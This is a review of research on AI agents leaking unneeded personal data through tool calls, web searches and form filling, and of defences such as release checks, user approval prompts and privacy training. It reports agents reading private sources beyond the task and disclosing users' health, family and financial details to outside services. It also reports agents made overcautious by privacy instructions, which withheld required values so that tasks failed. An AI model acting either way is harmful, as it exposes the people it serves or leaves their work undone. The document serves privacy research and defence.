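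Users cannot easily check which facts are at risk. When Jarin and colleagues asked the five assistants about each attribute, they recovered on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the assistants' memory pages displayed. The researchers then deleted the chats and, where the service allowed it, the saved memories. After 48 hours, all five assistants still revealed some attributes, and ChatGPT did so in up to 28% of its answers to direct questions about them.

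### Privacy instructions and removing data beforehand

Telling an agent to be discreet is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Roh and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to use irrelevant information, its rate of over-disclosure on Amazon rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. This result shows that such an instruction can fail, but the trial, with 13 invented users and one model in one program, was too small to show that it usually backfires.

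Zhang and colleagues tested a more detailed instruction, which named categories of private data, on five models and all 1,182 of their cases. Over-reading fell in every model, but more than half of it remained in each. GPT-5.1's rate dropped from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. This is stronger evidence because the sample is far larger, but it concerns what agents read, not what they send.

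Labelling the data itself was less effective. Some cases had a warning such as "CONFIDENTIAL" next to the private facts. After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked the model a question designed to draw out a private fact. Five of the ten models disclosed such facts at least three percentage points more often in cases with warnings than in cases without them, and only three disclosed them less often by that margin. The two groups contained different cases, so the warnings may not account for the whole difference.

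Removing unneeded data before the agent sees it is more reliable, since an agent cannot disclose a fact it does not have. Roh and colleagues had a model delete the irrelevant attributes from each request, then checked the result by hand. They report that the agents then completed up to 17.9 percentage points more of their tasks, and conclude that privacy and usefulness go together.

The 17.9-point gain is the largest of twelve results. The six results from Browser-Use improved by about eight points on average, though one got slightly worse. In AutoGen, five of the six results barely changed. Roh and colleagues also report an overall rise in Browser-Use from 73.4% to 99.4%, which is far more than the individual gains could produce.

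Another reason for caution is that the deleted attributes included wishes such as Bluetooth, and a request with fewer wishes is easier to fulfil. Browser-Use also relied on the model's own report of whether it had succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can buy test strips without knowing about its user's divorce, but weaker evidence that removing personal details improves the result from the user's point of view.

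### How to judge the measurements

An over-disclosure rate depends on whether researchers divide by opportunities, calls or tasks, so the denominator is the first thing to check. For example, if an agent handles one task with five calls and over-discloses at one of 20 opportunities, its rate is 5% of opportunities, 20% of calls and 100% of tasks. All three figures are correct, and a vendor could report whichever looks best.

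| Study | Main measure | How the researchers detected a leak | Models or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | Number of disclosures, and disclosures per action | Text matching and an AI judge | GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini |
| Hu and colleagues | Share of opportunities taken | Comparing tool logs with a list of facts | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of tasks with any over-reading | Comparing tool results with a list of facts | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight others |
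| Jarin and colleagues (email test) | Share of attributes leaked at least once, and average leakage rate | An AI judge | Gemini, as of mid-2026 |

#### Who decides what is unnecessary

All of these rates except the email test's depend on someone's decision about what the task required. Zhang and colleagues counted an item as unnecessary if the agent could complete the task correctly without it, even if the item would have been useful for confirmation. This resembles the legal test of removing each detail in turn, and has the advantage that others can repeat it. But it is strict, because a careful human assistant might reasonably check a second document to make sure the first was right.

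Hu and colleagues measured how far people agree on such decisions. Two people independently relabelled a tenth of the tasks and gave the same answer for 93% of the pairs of facts and tools. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both people were following a guideline that settled doubtful cases against disclosure, so the high score shows that people can apply the guideline consistently. It doesn't show that patients or clinics would make the same decisions.

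Necessity can also be a matter of degree. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, give the example of a user who wants an itinerary for a trip from Boston to Rio on April 26. A planner can manage with "a city in the US" and "late April", but an airline would need the exact city and date. A test that labels the date only as relevant or irrelevant cannot credit an agent for sending the vaguer version. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (2025) instead asks people which of nine versions of the same private fact they would let an agent share. The versions differ in detail and in how easily they identify someone.

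For a deployment, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for the work set the limit together with a privacy reviewer or subject expert. The agent should not set it, because the test is meant to examine the agent's judgement.

#### Invented users

All four teams used invented people, so no real person's secrets were at stake and the researchers knew exactly which facts to look for. But invented users tend to supply unusually many private facts. In a few lines, one of the test-strip prompts mentions the user's blood sugar history, medication, insurance, gym membership, meal deliveries and taste in electronics. Most people who want test strips would write less. The rates therefore describe how agents behave when there is plenty to leak, and a deployer cannot multiply them by its number of users to estimate how many leaks occur.

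Agents with access to real email may still face a similar problem. An inbox contains far more private detail than any of these prompts, and most of it is irrelevant to any given task.

#### AI judges

An AI judge can recognise paraphrases that an exact-word search would miss, but it also makes mistakes. Jarin and colleagues had two people label 500 responses and found that their judge, GPT-4.1, matched the agreed labels 99% of the time. Roh and colleagues checked their prompts by hand but report no comparable check of their judge, GPT-4o-mini.

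Their judge also received the list of irrelevant facts and the agent's stated next goal, neither of which a shop could see. Given that a user likes Apple products, the judge can interpret repeated clicks on a "Premium" filter as a sign of that preference. A shop that sees only the clicks might conclude that the customer likes expensive things, or that the agent sorts products badly. The counts of implicit disclosures are therefore less certain than those of explicit ones.

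Comparing a log with a prepared list, as Zhang and colleagues did for over-reading, avoids relying on an unreliable judge, but it detects only the facts on the list.

#### Old models

Newer versions have replaced the leading models in all of these studies. The oldest are GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which the findings about clicks depend on. Among the results that compare many models, the most recent are for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and they show that over-disclosure was still common in the first half of 2026. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) was published in October, but it evaluates a protective system with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it does not extend the evidence to later models.

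In these tests, models that were better at the tasks did not reliably send less unneeded personal data, so there is little reason to assume that greater capability has solved the problem in newer models. A deployer choosing between two current models would have to test both on its own tasks.

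## Checking and rewriting a call before it is sent

A deployer that cannot rely on its model to leave out unneeded data can add a release check, which is software that inspects each call after the model writes it and before it leaves the deployer's system. The check can pass the call, change it, hold it until the user decides, or block it. It cannot inspect searches that run on the model maker's servers, as Anthropic's do.

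### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

Li and Xu built ToolMinimize as a release check of this kind. In their example, a weather request names a cancer hospital, and the call's `location` argument contains the hospital's name, street address and ZIP code. ToolMinimize handles the call in four stages.

1. **Classify.** The software looks for private details in the arguments. More than 40 text patterns find items such as phone numbers and street addresses. A list of sensitive facilities catches the cancer hospital, and a rule about professions links "bankruptcy attorney" to financial trouble. Each detail goes into one of ten categories, which have sensitivity levels from 1 to 4.
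2. **Score.** The software calculates a privacy cost for the call and logs it.
3. **Analyse.** It works out what the tool needs. Developers can annotate a schema with the minimum, such as "city-level" for a weather location. Without an annotation, the software assumes that required fields are necessary and optional ones are not. It also has built-in rules for common tools, such as replacing calendar titles with generic ones.
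4. **Rewrite.** It changes the arguments using one or more of four operations.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes an optional field | Dropping a note that says "cardiology appointment at 2pm" from a weather call |
| Generalisation | Replaces a value with a broader one | "1275 York Ave, NY 10065" becomes "New York, NY" |
| Substitution | Inserts an invented value in a valid format | The user's email address becomes "user@example.com" |
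| Truncation | Shortens or rounds a value | A nine-digit ZIP code becomes a five-digit one |

The weather service receives "New York, NY" and returns the same forecast. If the software fails while processing a call, it blocks the call by default, but a developer can set it to send the original call or ask the user instead.

Substitution needs the most care, because the recipient may act on the invented value. For example, a shop that receives "user@example.com" may accept the order and send the receipt to an address the user can't access. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting private details from prompts with replacing them. When the user wanted a task carried out, an invented health detail damaged the response far more than a missing one, because the model based its answer on false information. Replacement worked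 slightly better than deletion when the user wanted sympathy or wanted to see how to do a financial calculation. A model scored the responses. The study tested prompts sent to a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about tool calls.

### Calculating the privacy cost

ToolMinimize calculates S × E × N for each private detail it finds and adds up the results:

privacy cost = Σ (S × E × N)

where

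- S is the sensitivity of the detail, from 1 to 4
- E is the exposure, which depends on the recipient: 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data processing contract, and 1.0 for an outside company without one
- N is 1 if the tool does not need the detail and 0 if it does

The table applies the formula to the weather call, first for a service with no contract and then for one under contract.

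| Detail | S | N | Cost without a contract (E = 1.0) | Cost with a contract (E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital name | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Street address | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| ZIP code | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| **Total before rewriting** | | | **10** | **8** |
| "New York, NY" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total after rewriting** | | | **0** | **0** |

Signing a contract with the weather service lowers the privacy-loss score by a fifth, while shortening the location lowers it to zero. A score of zero means only that the software found no unneeded information. The service still learns that someone is interested in New York.

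Li and Xu chose the weights themselves, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same in all 110 variations of the weights they tried.

The score is less useful for judging individual calls. It scores each detail separately and adds the results, so a name and a diagnosis score no higher together than apart, although together they reveal who is ill. Three AI judges rated how harmful each of 73 calls was, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the score, even after Li and Xu corrected a flaw in how the score handled messages. The judges rated most of the calls near the top of their scale, which left little variation for any score to match. A deployer can reasonably use privacy cost to compare two versions of a system, but has no evidence for a rule such as "block every call above 6".

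### How well ToolMinimize works

Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B without any protection in place. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting calls contained at least one unneeded private detail. All three models titled a calendar entry "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman", when "Appointment" would have been enough. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. Li and Xu wrote the requests to include personal information, and the models date from 2024, so the rates do not describe ordinary use of current assistants.

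They then ran ToolMinimize on 307 calls that models from the same three families wrote for a larger set of 90 scenarios. It reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. The reduction was 79% on schemas from 25 public MCP servers, none of which had annotations about necessary data. The median delay was under two milliseconds.

In a comparison on 60 scenarios with simulated models, rewriting calls reduced privacy leakage about as much as blocking them, and far more calls could still be sent. ToolMinimize, which rewrites calls, cut leakage by 73.6% and produced valid arguments in every scenario. A strict filter that blocked any call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside tool cut leakage by 73.2% but let calls through in only 3% of scenarios. An ordinary personal-data detector, which hides names and numbers without considering what the tool needs, cut it by 27.6%.

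"Valid arguments" means that the rewritten call fits the schema and still has every field marked as necessary, but a call can meet both conditions without doing what the user wanted. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios from start to finish against mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four all involved maps, and in each the software had removed an address that the route depended on. In another 50 scenarios, based on someone else's test design, only 60% of the rewritten calls were valid.

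The reductions also count only the details that the classifier found. By default, it finds 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and social security numbers. If the calls contained 100 unneeded identifiers, deleting the 44 or so that it found would be measured as a 100% reduction, though about 56 would remain. An optional language-processing component raises detection to 73.9% and adds 26 milliseconds, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to write the call. Many of the classifier's patterns assume American formats, so a European deployer will probably need to add its own.

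The classifier makes the opposite mistake too. In 20 harmless scenarios, it reported private data in four, and the software needlessly rewrote two.

An email tool requires a body, so the basic version treats everything in the body as necessary and would let the mention of panic attacks through. An optional extension uses a language model to check whether the task needs each private detail, then deletes the unneeded ones from the text. This raised the reductions to between 85% and 96%, but added about 0.8 seconds per call. The extension used GPT-4o, which runs on an outside company's servers. A deployer that copied this design could therefore send private details to a new recipient during the check, unless it already used that company's model or ran the checking model itself.

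### How ArguShield checks each value

ArguShield also intercepts a call before it is sent, but it makes a separate decision about each value and can involve the user. As *ArguShield* explains, the software tests a value in three ways:

- **Source:** did the value come from the user's current request, a saved profile, an earlier tool result, a retrieved page or the model's own guess?
- **Relevance:** does the task require the value, could it merely help, or does nothing in the request support it?
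- **Recipient:** may this particular tool receive this value for this purpose?

The software applies fixed rules to the answers to decide what to do with each value. It hides a value if the task doesn't support it, if the model seems to have made it up, or if this recipient should not have it. It sends a value without asking the user only if all three tests justify doing so. It holds any other value that might help with the task on the deployer's system until the user approves it.

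Suppose a user asks for a double room in Porto from 3 to 5 May. The assistant fills in the hotel's booking form and adds the user's name, phone number, passport number and home address from a saved profile. The table applies ArguShield's rules to a booking like this.

| Value | Source | Relevance | May the hotel receive it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, dates and room type | Current request | Required | Yes | Keep |
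| Name | Saved profile | Required | If the user agrees | Ask |
| Phone number | Saved profile | Helpful | If the user agrees | Ask |
| Passport number | Saved profile | Not needed to reserve a room | No | Hide |
| Home address | Saved profile | Not needed to reserve a room | No | Hide |

The hotel's system can check availability with the values in the first row. The software then prompts the user about the name and phone number, and never offers to send the other two. An airline selling an international ticket might properly receive the passport number, so the recipient test depends on the tool as well as the data. The software also logs each decision and its reasons, which would help a controller show what it did to limit disclosure.

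The researchers tested ArguShield on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and health care. Half were standard, and half were high-risk, with stricter limits on who could receive what. Four models wrote the calls: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. The main measure was the rate of unauthorised release, which is how often the software silently sent a value it should have hidden or asked about. The table shows averages for the four models.

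| Condition | Unauthorised release, standard tasks | Unauthorised release, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.84 | 0.76 | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield, user approves every question | 0.09 | 0.06 | 97% | 97% |
| ArguShield, user rejects every question | 0.09 | 0.06 | 93% | 93% |

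The 97% success rate assumes that the user approves every disclosure they are asked about. This assumption matters little for success, since a user who rejected everything would still get 93% of the tasks done. It matters more for privacy, but the release rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only values sent without asking the user. With a user who always agrees, approved values made up about 19% of all the values in the calls, and most of them could have stayed private without the task failing.

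The average also combines different rates for different kinds of data. On standard tasks, ArguShield wrongly released 2% of the most sensitive values, such as medical facts and passwords, but 55% of preferences, schedules and other details that the researchers considered minor. Some of these details may matter to the user, as when a meal preference suggests a religion.

Two further tests suggest that the rules work outside the tasks written for them. On tools from 26 public MCP servers, unauthorised release fell from 0.84 to 0.03. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, the earlier test of web agents, it fell from 0.75 to 0.13, while the share of completed tasks fell from 97% to 94%. However, the software judges relevance using each task's success criteria, which test designers write in advance. Real requests don't come with such criteria, so relevance will be harder to judge in deployment.

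### Privacy instructions compared with enforced checks

A privacy instruction adds almost no overhead, and the table shows that models given only this instruction leaked less than those using ArguShield in every comparison except Kimi-K2.7-Code on high-risk tasks, where the two were level. However, the instruction also lost about a quarter of the standard tasks and nearly a third of the high-risk ones, because models told to be careful also withheld values that the tool needed.

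Li and Xu found the opposite problem. Their instruction included examples of what to leave out, yet 36% of GPT-4o's calls, 50% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 76% of Llama's still contained an unneeded detail. Newer models may follow such instructions more strictly. The measures also differ, since Li and Xu counted a call as a failure if it contained a single unneeded detail.

A third study, *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested instructions and an enforced check with agents filling in web forms on mock websites for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake. The user gave the agent a short summary with everything the form required except one item, such as an order number. The agent could also open more private sources, such as account pages. Optional fields came with friendly text suggesting that extra information would speed things up. Agents often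 searched the private sources for the missing item, then put other things they had read there into the optional fields, including facts about the user's relatives and travelling companions.

Strict instructions about which sources to use and which fields to fill raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a leak from 10.3% to 23.3%, but lowered the overall success rate to 29.8%. (The paper gives the starting overall rate as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another.) In the travel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they wrote "N/A" in required fields, and the website rejected every form.

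Cheong and colleagues then let the agents fill in the forms without these instructions and had a separate model, GPT-5.5, check each form just before submission and clear any optional field containing information that was not in the user's summary. The over-disclosure score, which combines how many kinds of private data the agent disclosed with how sensitive they were, fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Disclosure about other people fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success stayed at 65%.

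Success could not have changed, because the check never alters required fields. This also means that private data in those fields gets sent. GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title from a private source into the required "professional experience" field, and the check left them there. ToolMinimize does rewrite required fields, which removes the hospital from the weather call but also ruins map searches. A deployer has to choose between these errors for each tool. Rewriting a required field is safe for a weather service, where a city is always enough, but unsafe for navigation.

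Checks that only block messages can also stop an agent from sharing facts it is allowed to share. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, using simulated conversations in which one person's agent asked another's for both permitted and private facts. They trained a guard model to block improper messages. In new conversations, the guarded agent protected 84% of the private facts, but the share of permitted facts it passed on fell from 79% to 69%. The guard did not explain how to fix a blocked message, so the agent sometimes kept resending it until it gave up and shared nothing.

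An adviser model that generated guidance on what to leave out before the agent wrote each message did better, protecting 94% of the private facts and passing on 81% of the permitted ones. A fixed instruction that the researchers had refined using earlier failures came close, protecting 85% and passing on 83%. When they searched for new ways to get past each defence, however, the instruction protected only 55% of private facts, compared with 80% for the adviser. Information-flow defences against prompt injection, which track where data came from and where it may go, also allow or block calls without rewriting them.

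The evidence favours using both a mild instruction and an enforced check. An instruction can reduce how much unneeded data the model writes into a call, but the deployer cannot predict when a model will ignore it or apply it too strictly. An enforced check treats the same value the same way each time if it uses fixed rules, and the deployer can see from its log what it missed. Neither ToolMinimize nor ArguShield has been tested on an agent's ordinary clicks, which Roh and colleagues found could disclose more than typed text.

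### Asking the user

People are poor at judging what a tool needs, so holding a value for their approval may not respect their wishes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share. Some requests deliberately included data the tool did not need, and participants were warned that this might happen. When they mistook unneeded data for necessary data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. When they recognised it as unneeded, they refused 62.5% of the time.

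Participants were more careful with data that sounded sensitive, sometimes too careful. They withheld a social security number in 46% of the cases where the tool needed it, but shared an unneeded workspace name 89% of the time. The data wasn't real, so people might be more cautious with their own records. They might also be less patient after many questions.

People also stop reading questions when they are asked too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, in some cases by switching on a mode that removes all prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. A question such as "Send your phone number to the Hotel Aurora?" shows the user what would be sent and to whom, which "Allow call to booking tool?" does not.

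Cheong and colleagues recommend asking the user for approval before the agent opens private sources. They point out that a user asked just before submission sees a form that already looks complete, and by then the agent has already read those sources.

A deployer can keep questions rare by reserving them for values that would cause serious harm if disclosed and that the task may need. If the user doesn't answer, the software should withhold the value. ArguShield's results suggest that this would cause few additional tasks to fail, since rejecting every question lowered success by only about four percentage points.

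### A query filter in use

In *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026), Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, describes a simpler check on the web searches in its chat product. The conversation stays inside a secure enclave, protected hardware that even Tinfoil cannot look into. One model writes the search query there, and another blocks it if it contains personal data. The filter does not rewrite queries, and the user receives an explanation when one is blocked.

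Tinfoil tested the filter on 8,976 customer messages from support conversations. About 22% of the messages led to a search, producing 1,955 queries, and the filter flagged 55. These contained items such as bank account numbers, passport numbers and vehicle registrations. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, four of the 55 were false alarms, and the filter missed two other queries it should have caught.

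Tinfoil reports this as 99.7% accuracy, but a filter that passed everything would have scored about 97%, because so few of the queries contained personal data. The filter caught 51 of the 53 queries it should have, which is a more informative figure. In a separate test on 1,000 texts that all contained personal data, it caught 95%. Most of the misses were account and phone numbers in unusual formats. The company ran both tests itself but has published the code and results.

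Nearly all the items Tinfoil lists are identifiers, so its tests provide little evidence of whether the filter would stop "Orme Textiles Brandt Holdings acquisition agreement", which contains no personal identifier, or a query that reveals a diagnosis without a name. A company that wanted to protect trade secrets would need a different policy and test.

Tinfoil decided against asking users to approve each query because one message can trigger several searches, and each approval would add delay and interrupt long tasks. Instead, the company tries to hide who is searching. All users' queries reach the search provider, Exa, from the same network address and with the same account key, and Exa has agreed not to store them. Tinfoil warns that it still has few users, so anyone who could force both companies to cooperate might match users to queries by timing. It advises people with strict privacy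 needs to leave personal data out of conversations when search is on.

### When the subject of the query is the secret

A release check works well when the private detail and the purpose of the call are separate, as when a weather request includes a hospital's name. In many sensitive requests they are the same. For example, a search for a bankruptcy lawyer has to mention bankruptcy. Li and Xu found five kinds of request that leaked under every privacy instruction they tried: searches about addiction, child custody and bankruptcy, looking up a clinic for sexually transmitted infections, and directions from home to a rehabilitation centre.

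Tinfoil reports a similar problem with identifiers. Most of the leaks it found occurred when a customer asked the assistant to verify an account number or identity document. Deleting the number leaves nothing to verify, and blocking the search protects the customer but means refusing the request.

Even when a query has to include something sensitive, rewriting can remove the details around it. If someone asks for an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting near 742 Evergreen Terrace, Springfield, the search needs the town but not the street address. The query then reveals that someone in Springfield is looking for a meeting, but not which house they live in.

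Deleting only the sensitive word often hides less than it appears to. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which attackers worked out removed information from the remaining text. Liu and colleagues give the mild example of a prompt that mentions both being a student and studying. If either fact is removed, the other still implies it.

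For these requests, the deployer has to change where the assistant looks or what it downloads. The assistant can answer medical questions from a reference collection on the deployer's own servers, and it could download a full list of community meetings in Springfield, as with the clinic's full timetable. If it must search outside, the deployer can at least make the subject of a query harder to link to the person by using a service that pools many users' queries, as Tinfoil does, provided that the query contains no name or address.

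Directions to the rehabilitation centre are harder, because a route needs both a starting point and a destination. Li and Xu suggest that the most the software can safely do without asking the user is give the map service the neighbourhood instead of the building. The user then has to find the last few streets alone or agree to tell the map service where they are going.

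## What a series of calls reveals together

A release check that inspects calls one at a time can approve every call in a task and still let a secret out if an observer can combine several calls to infer something that none of them contains. This is called the mosaic effect, a term familiar from disputes over national security documents, where a reader might piece together a secret from papers that are each safe to publish.

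*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) gives the example of Lee's Market, an invented retailer whose private files record that its online traffic grew 15% in 2020. A research assistant has to find that figure and use it in a question about public information, such as the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%. The assistant sends three web searches, first two about Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020 and then one about the Instagram figure.

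The company's name appears only in the first two searches and its growth rate only in the third, so a check of each search for confidential figures about Lee's Market would find nothing to remove. But someone who reads all three in order can see that the assistant stopped asking about the growth rate and began using the number 15%, probably because it had found the rate.

The first two searches were also unneeded, because the growth rate was in the company's own files and not on the web.

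### How much research assistants leak

Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 research tasks of this kind. Each is a chain of questions in which one answer becomes part of the next question, and 790 of the chains mix private company documents with public web pages. The observer, who could be a search provider or anyone who can read its logs, sees the web searches of one task in order, but not the private documents, the assistant's reasoning or its final answer. The study uses a language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, both as the observer and to judge whether the observer's guesses are right.

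The researchers measure three levels of leakage:

- **Intent:** the observer works out what the assistant is researching, such as Lee's Market's traffic growth.
- **Answers:** the observer can answer a question about the private documents when someone puts the question to it.
- **Full claims:** the observer states a private fact without any prompting, for example that the retailer's traffic grew 15% in 2020.

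The table gives the results for six models. The main measure, "Any private fact", is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one answer or claim fully or partly right. The "Answers" and "Full claims" columns count only full matches. The last column repeats the main measure after the researchers warned the models that outsiders might see their searches.

| Model | Tasks solved | Any private fact | Intent | Answers | Full claims | Any private fact, with warning |
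|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 34.8% |

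Gemma4-31B solved the most tasks and leaked private facts least often, so a model does not have to leak them to do the research. The warning cut Gemma4-31B's leakage by four-fifths but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash's. Where the warning helped, it mainly made the model search the web less, and the wording of the remaining searches changed little.

These rates come from a stress test. The researchers kept a web question only if searches for it were likely to contain the private value, and their observer sees the complete set of searches with no one else's mixed in. The rates also count every leak, including those from a single careless query. In one published example, one of the four searches includes the company's name, the improvement it made and the confidential figure of 15%, so the observer hardly needs the others.

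For the founder of Orme Textiles, the secret is that someone is researching a sale to Brandt Holdings. Gurung and colleagues call intent the weakest form of leakage, but that ranking suits a company whose secrets are numbers.

### Training a model to leak less

Training a model only to solve the tasks made the leakage worse. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, while the share in which it leaked a private fact rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent an average of 7.4 web searches per task, up from 3.8, so the observer had more searches from which to infer private facts.

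They then added a penalty for leakage, calculated each time the model plans its next searches. A task can take the model more than 30 steps, and a single penalty at the end would apply to harmless steps as well as harmful ones. The penalty still applies to the whole batch of searches planned in a step, so a harmless query can be penalized along with a revealing one.

A small classifier estimates the probability *P* that a list of searches leaks a private fact. The penalty for a batch is the larger of two costs:

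direct cost = max(0, P(batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(batch and earlier batches) − max(P(earlier batches), 0.5))

The direct cost applies when a batch of calls leaks information by itself. The mosaic cost applies when a batch makes earlier batches, from the current question and the one before it, more revealing. The table works through the formula with made-up probabilities.

| Batch | P(batch) | P(earlier batches) | P(all together) | Direct cost | Mosaic cost | Penalty |
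|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches for Lee's Market's traffic growth | 0.30 | None yet | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A search for Instagram's 15% share | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A search naming both Lee's Market and 15% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The Instagram search would receive no penalty if the classifier evaluated it alone. The formula penalizes the batch that completes the disclosure but not the searches that named the company, although they did as much to expose the secret.

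With this penalty, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the tasks and leaked a private fact in 6.5%. Leakage was 15.1% when training used only the direct part of the penalty, and 14.5% when it penalised only what a batch added in combination, so both parts contributed.

The model achieved this by changing what it wrote in its searches, since the number of searches rose from 3.8 to 5.1 per task after training. The share of searches naming the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. In one task about a health company's move to cloud computing, the model trained only for success searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration 70% completion milestone Q1 2025 month official announcement", while the privacy-trained model searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025". Both models answered every question in the task correctly.

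StepFun-3.5-Flash had supplied the labels for training the classifier, so the model might have learned only to fool that one observer. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was not used in training. Opus recovered private facts in 52.0% of tasks before training and 14.3% after it. The improvement therefore holds for a second observer, although Opus found about twice as much as StepFun-3.5-Flash. After privacy training, Opus still worked out the intent in 75.7% of tasks, so the method protects figures in a company's files much better than it hides what the company is looking into.

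A deployer that cannot retrain its model can get part of the benefit of retraining with a filter. Gurung and colleagues tested one that records names from the private documents the assistant has read and deletes them from later web searches. Leakage by Qwen3-4B without retraining fell from 34.0% to 11.6%, and the model solved as many tasks as before. Deleting every named entity, including public ones, cut leakage to 3.8% but lowered the share of tasks solved to 42.5%.

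### Building a profile of a user

A recipient can also learn about the user from calls that have nothing to do with company secrets. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PrivacyTrace, a set of 1,000 invented users whose ages, countries, incomes and other traits follow population statistics. An assistant carried out four tasks for each user, one in each area (travel, health, shopping and career learning). The assistant used real MCP tools from 25 servers and made 67,950 calls, about 17 per task. A language model then tried to guess 17 facts about each user from the call trace, without seeing the conversation.

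| What the observer sees | Facts guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 17.97% |
| Calls to one server during a task | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in four tasks, linked to the same user | 32.77% |

An observer who guesses gets about three of 17 facts right. This rises to about four and a half when the observer sees one task, and to about five and a half when the observer links four tasks. Four of the 17 facts are identifiers (name, email address, phone number and government number), which are almost impossible to infer. The observer recovered only 35 of 16,000 identifiers, and 34 of those were names. Excluding identifiers, the observer gets about 34% of the facts right from one task, compared with roughly 23% by guessing.

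This is a moderate risk for any one user. An observer who sees one task learns one or two more facts than it could by guessing, and it often cannot tell which of its guesses are right. When Duan and colleagues asked it to select only the facts that the trace supported, fewer than half of its selections were correct. Guessing also accounts for much of some high scores. The observer named the user's citizenship correctly 58% of the time, but citizens of China and India each make up about a quarter of the invented population.

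The risk is greater for a service with many users because profiling them is cheap. The default observer model cost about $46 for 4,000 tasks, or just over one cent each. A wrong guess about someone's religion or health may also harm them if an advertiser or insurer acts on it. Although the model failed to recover names, a recipient that already has the user's account or address can attach the profile to it.

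Most of the information came from the arguments. With only tool names, server details and the order of calls, the observer's success rate was 14.53%, worse than guessing. Adding the arguments raised it to 27.71%, slightly higher than with the complete trace. Trimming arguments, as a release check does for single calls, should therefore reduce profiling too, although Duan and colleagues did not test any defence.

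The users were invented, so these figures are limited evidence about real people. The model that wrote the tasks saw each user's full profile, so the tasks may reflect the user's traits more closely than ordinary requests would. On the other hand, four tasks are far fewer than a regular user sends in a month.

### Inferring a request from encrypted traffic

A network observer can learn something from a series of calls even when it cannot read their arguments. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines assistants that run on the user's own computer and research a question by visiting many websites. They contact 70 to 140 domains per request. An internet provider or an employer's firewall can usually see each site's name, which appears when the computer looks up the site's network address and again in the opening messages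 of the encrypted connection.

To recover a request, the observer first runs a similar assistant on their own questions and records which domains the assistant visits. The observer then shows a language model five of these questions with their lists of domains, adds the list from the target's computer, and asks the model to infer the missing question. For example, a series of visits to clinic websites, medical sites and support forums could reveal that someone is asking about an abortion.

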